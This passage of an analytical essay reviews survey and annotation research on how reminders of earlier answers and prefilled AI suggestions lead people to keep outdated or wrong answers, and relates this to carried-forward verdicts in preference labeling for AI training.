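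Jäckle and Lynn used the reactive questions to check how many of the recorded job changes were real. Of 97 employed people who had started their current job before the previous round of interviews, 49 had a job change in their reconstructed histories. When interviewers asked directly whether the occupation and employer were still the same, only 7 people reported a change. About 86 percent of the recorded changes were therefore spurious.

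Many of the changes at the seam came from how Jäckle and Lynn joined the interviews. When someone's two accounts of the same period disagreed, the researchers recorded a change in the month after the first interview. Such conflicts produced 77 percent of the changes at the seam in the groups without a proactive reminder. They couldn't arise in the proactive group, because its members gave only one account of the earlier period. Part of the improvement therefore followed automatically from the design and isn't evidence that anyone remembered better. A preference tool that displays the old verdict would reduce disagreement between rounds in much the same way.

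Jäckle and Lynn found no sign that the reminder hid real changes. People who heard it reported an average of 0.30 changes since the previous interview, and the others reported 0.27, a difference that could easily be chance. This is reassuring, but they had no outside record of who had really changed jobs. If the reminder helped some people remember changes and led others to overlook them, the two effects could have cancelled out in the averages.

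For benefits, ISER did have official records. Jäckle reports that 76 percent of changes in people's sources of income fell at the seam with fresh questions, 64 percent with reactive reminders and 58 percent with proactive ones. In the records, the share was 8 percent. Both kinds of reminder also led people to report benefits they would otherwise have left out, without increasing reports of benefits they weren't receiving. So reminders helped people remember, but they still badly misdated the changes they reported.

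Reactive questions worked less well elsewhere in the experiment. They did not significantly reduce the implausibly frequent changes in the details of people's jobs, while proactive reminders reduced several of them. Interviewers also queried any change in pay of more than 10 percent, which meant querying 59 percent of respondents. All but one of those respondents said the change was real, so the check took a lot of time and found very little.

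The share of people who confirm a reminder of their earlier answer means little unless we know how many of the reminders were wrong. Jäckle concludes that there is no evidence of people simply agreeing with what they are told, partly because slightly fewer than 100 percent of respondents confirmed their earlier activity (nearly 99 percent at ISER). But if 3 percent of the reminders were wrong and people let 64 percent of those stand, as in the German benefits survey described earlier, about 99 percent would still confirm. Jäckle leaves open whether reminders reduce errors or only make them repeat from one interview to the next.

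### The Census Bureau's redesign

The Census Bureau tested reminders on a much larger scale when it redesigned SIPP in 2004. In the 2001 questionnaire, interviewers asked about some subjects, such as health insurance, without any reminder. For others, they mentioned the earlier answer and then asked the usual question about the new period. In *Use of Dependent Interviewing Procedures to Improve Data Quality*, Moore, Bates and colleagues (2006) considered this a weak reminder because it didn't ask people to think about whether the earlier situation had continued. From 2004, interviewers asked about this directly. If someone had been receiving food stamps at the previous interview, the interviewer asked whether this record was correct. If the person had received them only in the month before, the interviewer asked whether the food stamps had continued.

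*Seam Bias in the 2004 SIPP Panel* (Moore, 2008) compared 47,462 adults interviewed with the old questionnaire and 66,523 interviewed with the new one. It covered 15 topics for which the reminders had changed. On every topic, a smaller share of the recorded changes fell at the seam with the new questionnaire. If changes had been spread evenly over the months, the share would have been 20 percent. The table shows results for four of the topics, with the old questionnaire first and the new one second.

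| Subject | Share of all changes that fell at the seam | "Yes" answers that became "no" at the seam | "No" answers that became "yes" at the seam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | 85.0% → 74.3% | 23.6% → 9.3% | 38.0% → 37.7% |
| Food stamps | 64.2% → 53.7% | 16.6% → 7.7% | 31.4% → 31.3% |
| Private health insurance | 81.7% → 67.9% | 5.5% → 2.0% | 42.9% → 40.1% |
| Income from annuities, estates and trusts | 74.7% → 49.7% | 60.5% → 14.4% | 26.8% → 24.8% |

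The two right-hand columns are the most informative. Interviewers reminded only people whose last answer had been "yes", and changes from "yes" to "no" became significantly rarer for 14 of the 15 subjects. Changes from "no" to "yes" showed no consistent trend. The Census Bureau didn't assign people to the questionnaires at random, and the two groups were three years apart, but a difference in the economy or the interviewers would probably have affected changes in both directions. For employment, where interviewers used the same reminder in both years, the results were almost identical. Together, these results are good evidence that the reminders caused the drop.

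The reminder made only one answer harder to abandon, which should concern anyone designing a one-sided default. If a preference tool pre-filled only the verdicts that earlier labelers had been confident about, later labelers might overturn those verdicts less often while changing the rest as freely as before.

Moore had no official records to show whether the "yes" answers that survived in 2004 were true. Encouragingly, for 13 of the 15 subjects, people reported more change between months covered by the same interview, which is hard to explain if they were just agreeing with everything. The seam effect remained large in 2004, when changes in public health insurance were more than 11 times as frequent at the seam as elsewhere.

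SIPP also had a true carry-forward default. Once someone had reported having Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, the survey recorded "yes" at all later interviews without asking again. People who enroll in Medicare normally keep it for life, so a correct "yes" almost never goes out of date, and c in the earlier model of wrong defaults is close to zero. A preference verdict, by contrast, can go out of date when the guidelines are revised.

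Reminders did not solve the Census Bureau's problem. According to the National Academies' *Quality of Key Estimates*, the bureau later cut SIPP's interviews from three a year to one and introduced an event history calendar, which helps people date events by relating them to others. The main aims were to save money and ask less of respondents, but there was also some hope of reducing the seam effect.

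### Fewer changes without better answers

In all these comparisons, success meant recording fewer changes at the seam, but reminders can reduce that number either by preventing false changes or by hiding real ones. Suppose that 2,000 people answered correctly last time and that the correct answer has since changed for 100 of them. With fresh questions and a 5 percent error rate, the survey records 95 real changes and 95 false ones, or 190 in all. Suppose instead that a reminder prevents every false change, but people fail to correct 64 percent of the outdated answers. The survey then records 36 changes. A researcher who knew that 190 was much too high might welcome this result, although the survey now misses 59 real changes that fresh questions would have recorded.

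To tell the two effects apart, researchers need to know the right answers. In *Seam Effects in Quantitative Responses*, Conrad, Rips and Fricker knew them because they had invented the facts participants had to remember. Every week for six weeks, they mailed participants a questionnaire with 32 questions, such as whether the household had spent more or less than $2 on milk and cream. Half of the dollar amounts stayed the same from week to week, and the others varied. After the third and sixth weeks, participants came to the laboratory and tried to recall the amounts printed in the questionnaires.

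One of their two studies tested reminders on 35 adults. At the second session, 20 of them heard the amounts they had given for week 3, whether right or wrong, before answering about weeks 4 to 6. The other 15 got no reminder. When the true amount had not changed, the reminder made the jump in reported amounts between weeks 3 and 4 much smaller, and so closer to the true change of zero. But it barely improved accuracy. People who heard it gave the exact amount 9.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for the others. Someone who had wrongly said $5 at the first session was more likely to say $5 again after a reminder.

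The study shows that agreement between two rounds can improve while accuracy stays the same. It does not show that reminders hide real change. For the amounts that varied, the reminder had no clear effect on the size of the jump. The study was also small, and the task was so hard that about nine answers in ten were wrong in both groups.

The other study, with 55 adults, suggests that the layout of a questionnaire can also make people repeat themselves. Some participants answered about one item, such as milk and cream, for all three weeks before moving to the next item. Others answered about every item for one week before moving to the next week. For amounts that had changed every week, the first group gave three identical answers 49 percent of the time, and the second group 19 percent. Accuracy was again similar, at 13 and 11 percent. When a preference form asks several similar questions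 about one pair on a single screen, labelers may repeat an answer even if the form doesn't show their earlier judgments.

Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders (2014), in *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures*, tested both kinds of reminder on income reports in a Dutch panel with four rounds of interviews. They concluded that proactive reminders carried some risk of making the data worse, and that reactive ones did not. This fits the idea that people should answer before they see the old value, although the ISER experiment suggests that reactive reminders may also improve the data less than proactive ones.

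Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders had to separate error from real change statistically, using a quasi-simplex model. In this model, a person's true income in each round depends on their true income in the round before, plus some real change, and each report is the true income plus an error. If a report jumps up and then returns to its old level, the model attributes the jump mostly to error. In its basic form, the model also assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated. A reminder can break that assumption because people may repeat the same wrong figure in every round, which makes the error look like a stable part of their true income.

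### Separating change from error with a second source

Pankowska, Bakker and colleagues (2021), in *Dependent Interviewing*, dealt with this problem by adding a second source of information. Until the end of 2009, interviewers for the Dutch Labour Force Survey used a "remind, still" question about employment contracts. If someone had reported a temporary contract three months earlier and hadn't changed jobs, the interviewer asked, "Last time you had a temporary contract. Is this still the case?" Interviewers asked people who joined the survey from 2010 onwards about their contract without the reminder. Statistics Netherlands dropped it because the questionnaire's complicated routing led to mistakes. Since that reason had nothing to do with the labor market, the change gave the researchers a natural experiment, with 86,075 people aged 25 to 55 who had joined the survey in 2009 or 2010.

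They analyzed the answers with a hidden Markov model, which treats each person's true contract type as a hidden state that can change between interviews, and each answer as a report of that state that may be wrong. The pattern of answers over time helps show which recorded changes are real. For example, suppose that there are only two kinds of contract, that 5 percent of contracts change between interviews, and that 5 percent of answers are wrong. If one person's answers are temporary, temporary, permanent, temporary, a single wrong answer is 19 times as likely to have produced the sequence as two real changes. If another person's answers are temporary, temporary, permanent, permanent, a single real change is 19 times as likely to have produced the sequence as a temporary contract throughout with two wrong answers at the end. In practice, researchers also have to estimate the rates of change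 and error, by finding the values that best fit everyone's answers.

As in the income study, this reasoning fails if people repeat their mistakes. Someone who says "temporary" at every interview may have a temporary contract, or may have misunderstood the question each time. Pankowska and colleagues therefore linked the survey to the Dutch Employment Register, which draws mainly on data that employers report to the tax authorities. If a is a person's sequence of survey answers, b the matching sequence of register entries and x a possible sequence of true contracts, the basic model with two sources is

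P(a, b) = Σₓ P(x₁) × ∏ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) × ∏ P(aₜ | xₜ) × ∏ P(bₜ | xₜ).

The sum runs over every possible sequence of true contracts. The first two factors give the probability of each sequence, and the last two give the probability of the observed survey and register data if that sequence were true. The register doesn't have to be perfect, since the model estimates its errors too.

Pankowska and colleagues then relaxed the assumption that errors are unrelated. They let a survey answer depend on the previous answer and the previous true contract, and let error rates differ by whether the interviewer had used the reminder. In their terms, a random error depends only on the person's present contract, while a systematic error also depends on the past. They looked for two systematic errors that a reminder might encourage. Respondents might repeat a "temporary" answer that had been wrong from the start,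 or they might still say "temporary" after their contract had changed, which is spurious stability.

The reminder clearly reduced random error. Among people who really had a temporary contract, it lowered the odds of wrongly reporting a permanent one by 47 percent. It also lowered their odds of wrongly reporting "other", meaning no paid job, by about 37 percent. Pankowska and colleagues found no significant effect of either kind on systematic error, and they conclude that the reminder improved the data overall.

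The second finding is much weaker than the first. Among people whose contract had changed from temporary to permanent, the reminder raised the log-odds of still saying "temporary" by an estimated 2.23 (standard error 8.37), which would make the odds about nine times as high. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −14 to 19, so the true effect could be anything from almost eliminating this error to making it nearly certain. The other three estimates for systematic error are about as imprecise, and one of them has opposite signs in the paper's text and its table. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the reminder hid real changes.

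Pankowska and colleagues suggest a reason why the reminder didn't make people repeat old errors more often. Even without it, someone who had wrongly reported a temporary contract had a more than 99 percent chance of doing so again three months later if the true contract hadn't changed, so a reminder could hardly raise that. These people presumably misunderstood their contracts, and their answers would have passed a consistency check. But this explanation applies only to repeated errors, so it doesn't rule out that the reminder made people less likely to report real changes.

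The reminder also affected very little of the survey. People who heard it supplied 3.3 percent of the observations, and the comparison group supplied 2.3 percent. About 91.5 percent came from people who had reported a permanent contract at the previous interview and hadn't changed jobs since. Interviewers didn't ask these people about their contract, and the survey copied "permanent" forward. This carry-forward default applied both before and after 2010, so the study had no comparison group for it. It probably did little harm where the first answer was right, since few employers turn a permanent contract into a temporary one. But a person who had said "permanent" by mistake couldn't correct it without changing jobs.

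## Why people let a wrong earlier answer stand

Survey organizations have twice accidentally reminded people of the wrong earlier answer, and both times most people didn't correct it. The remedy for preference labels depends on the reason. Higher pay or shorter sessions might help a labeler who isn't trying, but not one who reads both responses carefully and still can't tell that the earlier label is wrong.

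### What might keep an old answer in place

Survey researchers worry most about satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the best one. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, divides careful answering into four steps: interpreting the question, searching memory, combining what comes to mind into a judgment, and choosing a response. People who satisfice weakly take all four steps carelessly. A labeler who stops reading after finding one point in favor of the earlier answer would be doing this. Strong satisficing means skipping the search and the judgment and choosing something that looks reasonable, such as the status quo, as a labeler would by pressing Enter without reading.

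Krosnick expects more satisficing when the question is hard and when the person is less able or less motivated. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write the theory as

P(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation),

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. The formula implies that low motivation does the most harm on hard questions. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles, of which 64 examined more than one of the three factors. Only half of those 64 reported that the factors strengthened or weakened each other's effects. Just one of the 141 articles measured endorsement of the status quo, which is the kind of satisficing most like keeping a default.

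Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Krosnick reports that, across ten studies, an average of 52 percent of people agreed with a statement but only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. Some of this gap may come from satisficing, since people tend to look for reasons to agree first, and some may come from politeness. If acquiescence keeps old answers in place, people would say yes to "Is that still the case?" even when the answer has changed, and to "Has that changed?" even when it hasn't.

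People may also say that nothing has changed because they have learned that this answer spares them further questions, which survey researchers call motivated misreporting. It should be most common among people who are short of time and quick enough to see which answer leads to fewer questions. The wording of the question should not affect their answers.

Research on defaults suggests that a displayed answer tends to stay because changing it takes an action, a tendency called response inertia. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people disproportionately kept to the status quo in experiments, as did university staff making real choices about health and retirement plans. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes one of the experiments, in which people choosing among hypothetical investments were more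 likely to pick an option when it was labeled as the status quo. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis of published studies in which making an option the default had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to roughly three quarters.

People may keep a default to save effort or because they read it as a recommendation. *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* adds that they may experience giving it up as a loss. A labeler has little to lose by changing a verdict, but could easily assume that a prefilled "Response B" is the answer the project team wants.

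Anchoring can occur even when people have no wish to agree or save effort. *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data* treats anchoring and acquiescence as separate sources of mistakes. If people were asked "Do you spend more than $2,000 a month?", acquiescence would make them more likely to say yes whatever the amount, while anchoring would pull their own estimates towards $2,000.

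Finally, people may try to answer well but be unable to tell whether anything has changed. The reminder is then the best information they have.

| Explanation | Who should keep the most wrong answers | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | People with little motivation or ability, above all on hard questions | More motivation or an easier task |
| Acquiescence | Agreeable people | Wording in which "yes" means a change |
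| Motivated misreporting | Busy people who foresee the follow-up questions | The same number of questions after either answer |
| Response inertia | Anyone for whom changing the answer takes more work than keeping it | Equal effort for both |
| Anchoring | Anyone who sees the old answer, even if they must give a complete new one | Hiding the old answer |
| Difficulty | People who can't easily detect the change, however hard they try | Making the change easier to see |

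### A wrong reminder in 393 German households

The 64 percent figure in the earlier model of wrong defaults comes from Labour Market and Social Security, a yearly German household survey conducted partly to find out who receives a means-tested unemployment benefit. In the third round, some households said that their benefit had ended. While preparing the fourth round, the survey's staff mistakenly coded 393 of these households as still receiving it at the time of the third.

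Eggs and Jäckle reproduce the question that followed. The interviewer told the head of the household that they had reported receiving the benefit at the last interview, and asked until what month and year they had received it without interruption. They had actually reported not receiving it. This resembles experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers show people a choice they didn't make, except that here the error was unintentional.

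The interviewer never asked whether the reminder was correct, so people could reject it only by volunteering an objection instead of an answer. In this respect the question was more like a silent carry-forward default than "Is that still the case?" would have been. About 30 percent of the 393 people objected. Another 47 percent said the benefit had ended between the two interviews, 18 percent said they were still receiving it, and 5 percent said it had ended and begun again.

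Some people who didn't object were right not to, because the reminder was true. Eggs and Jäckle had official records for 354 households. The reminder was false for 280 of them and true for the 74 mentioned earlier, which had misreported their benefits. People let it stand 64 percent of the time when it was false and 92 percent when it was true. The two rates would have been about the same if people had ignored what the interviewer said, so at least some were comparing the reminder with their own memory.

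People who let a false reminder stand usually still reported their present situation correctly. Among those who accepted one, 12.0 percent gave the wrong answer about whether they were receiving the benefit now, compared with 1.0 percent of those who objected. The other 88 percent were able to correct the record because the interviewer asked them about the present. A preference form has no such follow-up question, so the verdict that the labeler accepts becomes the label.

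The reminder may not have caused the whole difference between 12 percent and 1 percent. People who accepted it tended to have more complicated histories and might have made more mistakes anyway. Of the 22 people who misreported their present status, 9 failed to mention a benefit they were receiving. A reminder that they had been receiving the benefit is unlikely to have caused that mistake.

The complexity of a household's history was the best predictor of acceptance. Among people who had gone on and off the benefit several times around the date of the third interview, 84 percent let the false reminder stand, compared with 60 percent of the rest. With other characteristics held constant, each additional period on the benefit raised the probability of acceptance by about 18 percentage points. Each additional month between the end of the benefit and the interview lowered it by about one point,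 in line with the fall from 80 to 48 percent described earlier. People are more likely to be unsure whether a payment had stopped by the time of an interview a year ago if it stopped close to the interview than if it stopped a year before it.

Measures of low motivation did not predict whether people accepted the reminder. Those whom the interviewer judged uninterested accepted it 65 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the others. People who rounded most of their figures elsewhere in the questionnaire, a common sign of low effort, accepted it 55 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences for people who gave identical ratings down a whole list or often answered "don't know".

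Eggs and Jäckle conclude that recall difficulty, not satisficing, mainly explains the result. Their evidence for difficulty is good, but their evidence against low motivation is weaker. Holding other characteristics constant, they estimate that acceptance was 5 percentage points higher among respondents who lacked interest, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −10 to 19. That range includes effects large enough to matter to a labeling project. The study also measured interest crudely, using the interviewer's impression. *What leads to measurement errors* compared three large US surveys with official records and found that mistakes in reporting benefits were associated with both poor recall and poor cooperation in the survey as a whole.

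The evidence on personality and ability is also inconclusive. More agreeable people accepted the reminder more often in one analysis, but the effect was no longer significant once Eggs and Jäckle controlled for other personality traits. Better-educated people accepted it 60 percent of the time and less-educated people 69 percent, but this difference could be due to chance.

The interviewers may also have mattered, because people who had the same interviewer tended to respond alike. No interviewer had more than seven of these households, which is too few to say why. Jäckle and Eckman (2016), in *Is that still the same?*, mention the possibility that interviewers turned reminder questions into statements, which invites people to agree. Other researchers often heard interviewers do this in recordings of a British survey.

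Everyone in the German group had received the benefit fairly recently, so the false reminder was believable. Eggs and Jäckle expect that people who had never received it would object far more often. Carried-forward preference labels are more like this believable reminder, because both responses answer the same prompt and an experienced labeler can usually think of something in favor of either.

### An earlier mistake in the United States

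Eggs and Jäckle also describe a similar accident in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which Alison Aughinbaugh and Rosella Gardecki analyzed in 2008. Staff took the reminder about a type of welfare payment from the interview before last instead of the last one. For 610 people, the answers in those two interviews differed, so the interviewer told them they had said the opposite of their most recent answer. Only a third corrected the interviewer.

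Aughinbaugh and Gardecki had no records of who had received the payment. Some of the 610 had presumably answered wrongly at the last interview, so the older answer was true and they were right to accept it. In Germany, removing such people lowered the acceptance rate only from 70 to 64 percent. If removing them had a similar effect in the United States, a majority would still have accepted a false reminder.

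In the American data, people who scored higher on an intelligence test were more likely to correct the interviewer, and so were people whom interviewers rated as more honest. These results suggest a larger role for ability than the German data do, perhaps because a test measures ability better than years of schooling do. The link between ability and correcting the interviewer is consistent with both satisficing and question difficulty, since a question that is easy for one person may be hard for another.

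### Asking about stability or about change

Jäckle and Eckman tested the explanations by varying the question. They used two rounds of a British panel, with 1,299 people in 2010 and 474 in 2014, and a German telephone survey that interviewed 1,325 people twice, a year apart. In all three studies, they reminded people of an earlier answer and randomly varied the question that followed. Some people heard "Is this still the case?" and others "Has this changed?" In 2014 and in the telephone survey, some heard both options in one question. The telephone survey also had one group who heard the reminder followed by the full original question, and another who answered afresh with no reminder.

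In the British study of 2010, the odds of reporting a change were almost three times as high with "Has this changed?" as with "Is this still the case?", which looks like acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. But when interviewers then asked for the new answer, many people gave the old one again. After these corrections, the odds were only about 1.5 times as high, and in 2014 no significant difference remained. In the German telephone survey, the difference was reversed, with "Has this changed?" drawing fewer reports of change. Acquiescence cannot explain that result, especially since, according to Krosnick, people acquiesce more by telephone than face to face.

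Al Baghal (2016), in *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors*, compared face-to-face interviews with web questionnaires, using 7,152 answers from the same British panel. (Some came from the 2010 round, so the two papers are not independent evidence.)

| How people answered | Reminder question | Reported a change at first | Still reported one after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
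| Face to face | "Is that still the same?" | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Face to face | "Has that changed?" | 19.9% | 9.3% |
| Web | "Is that still the same?" | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Web | "Has that changed?" | 6.8% | 3.8% |

At first, the wording made a large difference only when an interviewer was present. People took back 264 reports of change, 198 of them in face-to-face interviews with the "changed" wording. Al Baghal thinks some people were acquiescing to the interviewer, but also suggests "no" is a confusing way to say that everything is as before. Jäckle and Eckman add that some of these people may have been right to report a change. Someone who has left one full-time job for another has experienced a change, but gives the same answer as before when asked whether they work full-time. A labeler on an annotation form has no interviewer to please, so the web results are probably the better guide.

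Most of the questions were about facts, but Al Baghal also included two about opinions, which asked how people rated their health and whether they wanted to move house. With the "still" wording, people reported a change in 8.8 percent of opinions and 8.4 percent of facts. With the "changed" wording, they reported a change in 17.2 percent of both. These opinions are the closest thing in the survey experiments to a preference, and people seem to have treated reminders about them much like reminders about facts. However, nobody can check whether a person still wants to move, so similar rates of reported change don't imply similar rates of error.

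### How far the tests rule out low effort

Jäckle and Eckman looked for satisficing more directly by measuring who was likely to do it. In the telephone survey, they tested people's memory, asked three quiz questions with tempting wrong answers, and asked what else people had been doing during the call. If people less able or willing to think tended to say yes, the gap between the two wordings should have been larger for them. Only one such comparison was significant, and it ran in the opposite direction. The gap was also no larger for agreeable people. Busy people reported more change rather than less, which counts against motivated misreporting. The "still" wording also didn't make people think more about what had stayed the same, judging by the thoughts they reported.

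Tests that compare answers to "Is this still the case?" and "Has this changed?" are good at detecting people who say yes to everything, but much less good at detecting people who keep the old answer because it is easiest. Those people would say yes to the first question and no to the second, so both wordings would show no change and the gap between their results would not grow. A carry-forward default in a preference tool would encourage this behavior.

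If people relied on the reminder of their earlier answer to save effort, those who make less effort would report less change under both wordings. The telephone survey's evidence for this is mixed. People with poorer working memory did report less change under either wording, but people who were doing other things during the call reported more. Both groups may also have differed from other respondents in how much their lives had really changed. Jäckle and Eckman's finding of no satisficing therefore applies mainly to acquiescent answers, and leaves open whether some people kept old answers to save effort.

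The researchers could link 96 percent of people in the telephone survey to official records on jobs and benefits. All the reminders reduced the amount of change people reported. Yet the survey and the records agreed about change in 85.4 percent of cases overall, with no significant difference between formats, including questions asked without a reminder.

The records showed no change in about nine in ten cases, so the overall rate in this result is a poor measure of whether people notice real changes, which a labeling project would need to know. When someone had started a job or benefit between the interviews, the most common mistake was to report having had it at both, even with fresh questions. When someone had stopped, more than 30 percent reported not having had it at either interview. The answer was often already wrong at the first interview, before any reminder. Only about 540 cases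 involved a real change, or roughly 110 for each of the five formats, so the comparison could have missed a moderate tendency of one format to hide change.

The formats did differ for jobs and benefits that had continued throughout. People asked "Is this still the case?" or "Has this changed?" were more likely to report these correctly at both interviews than people who answered afresh. Jäckle and Eckman recommend the "still" wording because it shared this advantage and led to fewer reports of change that people then took back. That is a reason to prefer it to "Has this changed?" once researchers have decided to use reminders, but it doesn't show that the "still" wording catches more real changes.

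### Why doubt favors the old answer

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, does not explain the pattern of answers across question wordings. Motivated misreporting, or answering falsely to save effort, is a poor explanation for why people accepted the accidental false reminders in Germany. Most people who accepted the reminder then had to give the month and year the benefit had ended, so accepting it saved them little work.

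Response inertia is harder to judge, because a survey interview requires a reply whether or not the answer changes. In the telephone survey, one group heard the reminder and then the full original question, and was given no easy way to keep the old answer. This group reported more change than people who could simply say that the old answer still applied, perhaps because those people could keep it more easily. It reported less change than people who had no reminder, perhaps because of anchoring or better recall. The records do not show whether the additional changes were real. Inertia could be considerably stronger on an annotation form, where keeping a ranking may take one key press and changing it may take several actions.

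Difficulty is the most directly supported explanation, but it can't be the only one. Someone guessing whether a reminder is right should accept it about half the time. Yet 80 percent of the Germans whose benefit had ended shortly before the earlier interview accepted the reminder, so people who were unsure evidently tended to favor the record.

That can be a sensible policy. Suppose that 97 of every 100 reminders are correct and that wrongly accepting one is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. A person should then object only if their memory provides evidence stronger than 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, that the reminder is wrong. Similarly, a labeler who has found over hundreds of pairs that 90 percent of the defaults are right needs evidence stronger than 9 to 1 to change one. If a guideline revision then reverses 30 percent of the verdicts, odds of 7 to 3 should be enough, but a labeler who doesn't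 know how much has changed may still require 9 to 1 and so leave many stale labels in place without being lazy or careless.

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows which pairs would suffer. Let the displayed verdict be wrong, and let D be the difference in score by which the other response is now better. The labeler perceives D with some random error and changes the verdict only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold t. If the error follows the logistic distribution, the probability of leaving the wrong verdict in place is

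q = σ(t − D).

When the threshold t is 0, the displayed answer has no influence, and q is the probability of choosing the worse response on a blank form. Trust in the old answer and the effort of changing it both raise t, so acceptance rates alone can't separate their effects. The table compares t = 0 with t = 1, a value chosen only for illustration.

| How much better the other response now is (D) | Wrong labels on a blank form (t = 0) | Wrong defaults left in place (t = 1) |
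|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 69% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% |

Close comparisons produce the most errors in both columns. The default raises the error rate by 24 percentage points on the closest pair, but by only 3 on the clearest. It also makes the mistakes one-sided. A labeler who finds two responses almost equal could choose either on a blank form, but with a default will usually choose the response that won before.

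A comparison is close in this sense when the responses are hard to tell apart, even if they differ in quality. For example, two long medical answers may differ only in that one gives a dangerous dose. A labeler who misses the dose sees two equally good answers and has no reason to change the choice already on the screen.

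## What prefilled and preceding labels do to annotators

Annotation experiments are closer to preference labeling than surveys are, because annotators judge material in front of them instead of recalling facts about their lives. Some experiments test the effect of a label, nearly always supplied by a model, that is already on the screen when the annotator starts. Others test whether the previous item influences the annotator when the form is blank, so any carry-over comes from the annotator and not the form.

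### Suggested themes in a subjective task

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked crowdworkers to read excerpts from group conversations and mark the themes in each. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. One group worked without help, and the other three saw themes suggested by GPT-4. Of those three, one saw the suggestions as a line of text, another saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted options on the form. Five people labeled each excerpt in each of the four versions. The full experiment, which was preregistered, also included a second dataset and a second model, and collected 7,000 annotations from 350 people.

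The share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five annotators applied rose from 40 percent without suggestions to between 81 and 87 percent with them, depending on how the form displayed the suggestions. The share that all five applied rose from 8 percent without suggestions to 38 percent with highlighting.

Response inertia cannot explain most of this shift, because the groups that saw a line of text had to select every label themselves, and most of them still agreed with GPT-4. Highlighting may have added to the shift, since 38 percent of labels were unanimous in the highlighted version, compared with 28 percent in the group with suggestions that had the lowest share.

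The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions, making it one of the rarest themes, and in 19 with the line of text. A health department using these labels to plan a vaccination campaign might have concluded that statistics mattered to many more people.

Schroeder and colleagues also graded GPT-4 with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the right labels and for not adding wrong ones. Its average score was 0.47 against the labels people gave unaided and 0.79 against the labels they gave after seeing its suggestions. The second model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. An AI judge would get a similar boost if a project graded it against preference labels people made by reviewing its verdicts.

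None of this proves that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the task has no agreed right answers. With 20 themes to check, people easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, found such omissions. In one case, a language model correctly applied the label "vegetarian", which the human annotators had missed, to an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" To avoid anchoring, the project reveals the model's labels only after annotators have given their own, much as a reactive survey question does. A preference labeler has less to gain from such reminders, because the form asks for a single choice and has no list of labels to check.

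Annotators took longer with suggestions, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to save time. They spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted ones and about 78 seconds with a line of text. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may account for the extra time. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on the test questions, which annotators failed about 12 percent of the time overall. These questions were easy, so the results might not reflect a subtle change in understanding. A project manager who asked annotators how the work was going would have heard positive reports even though the labels were moving toward GPT-4's.

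### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

That experiment had no right answers, so it could not measure how often people accept a wrong label. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task for which experts had already established the answers. Each of the 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports. Each table had a figure above it for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year, "according to the AI", and participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

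Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. The researchers also told half of the participants that the most accurate tenth would receive a bonus of £0.75. They then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

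People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as a theory of motivated misreporting or response inertia would predict, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent versus 66 percent), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

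In the earlier model of wrong defaults, the requirement raised q, the chance of leaving a wrong default in place, and lowered d, the chance of overturning a right one. The change in accuracy is

(share of defaults that are right) × (fall in d) − (share that are wrong) × (rise in q).

Four of the seven figures were wrong, so for accuracy to stay the same, d must have fallen by about 4 points for every 3 points that q rose. If the same changes occurred in a preference project where 90 percent of the defaults were right, accuracy would improve by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3, or 3.3 points. Average accuracy would rise even though labelers missed more of the outdated verdicts. A form that requires a written reason only when labelers overturn a verdict could have this effect.

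The kind of error mattered far more than any of the three experimental changes. Participants left a wrong figure in place about 18 percent of the time when it had a typing mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 23 percent of the time when it came from the wrong row or column of the table. When they had to apply the annotation rules to see that the figure was wrong, they left it 69 percent of the time, close to the 64 percent in the German benefits survey. This last kind of error is the most like a verdict that a guideline revision has made outdated, because the labeler has to apply the rule to notice either one.

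Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no clear difference to how people treated the rest. Three may be too few to build or destroy trust, and participants who can't recognize a wrong figure learn nothing from seeing one. The bonus made no clear difference either, but it was small and nine in ten participants could expect not to get it. Beck and colleagues suspect that people were already trying hard and were limited by the difficulty of the task.

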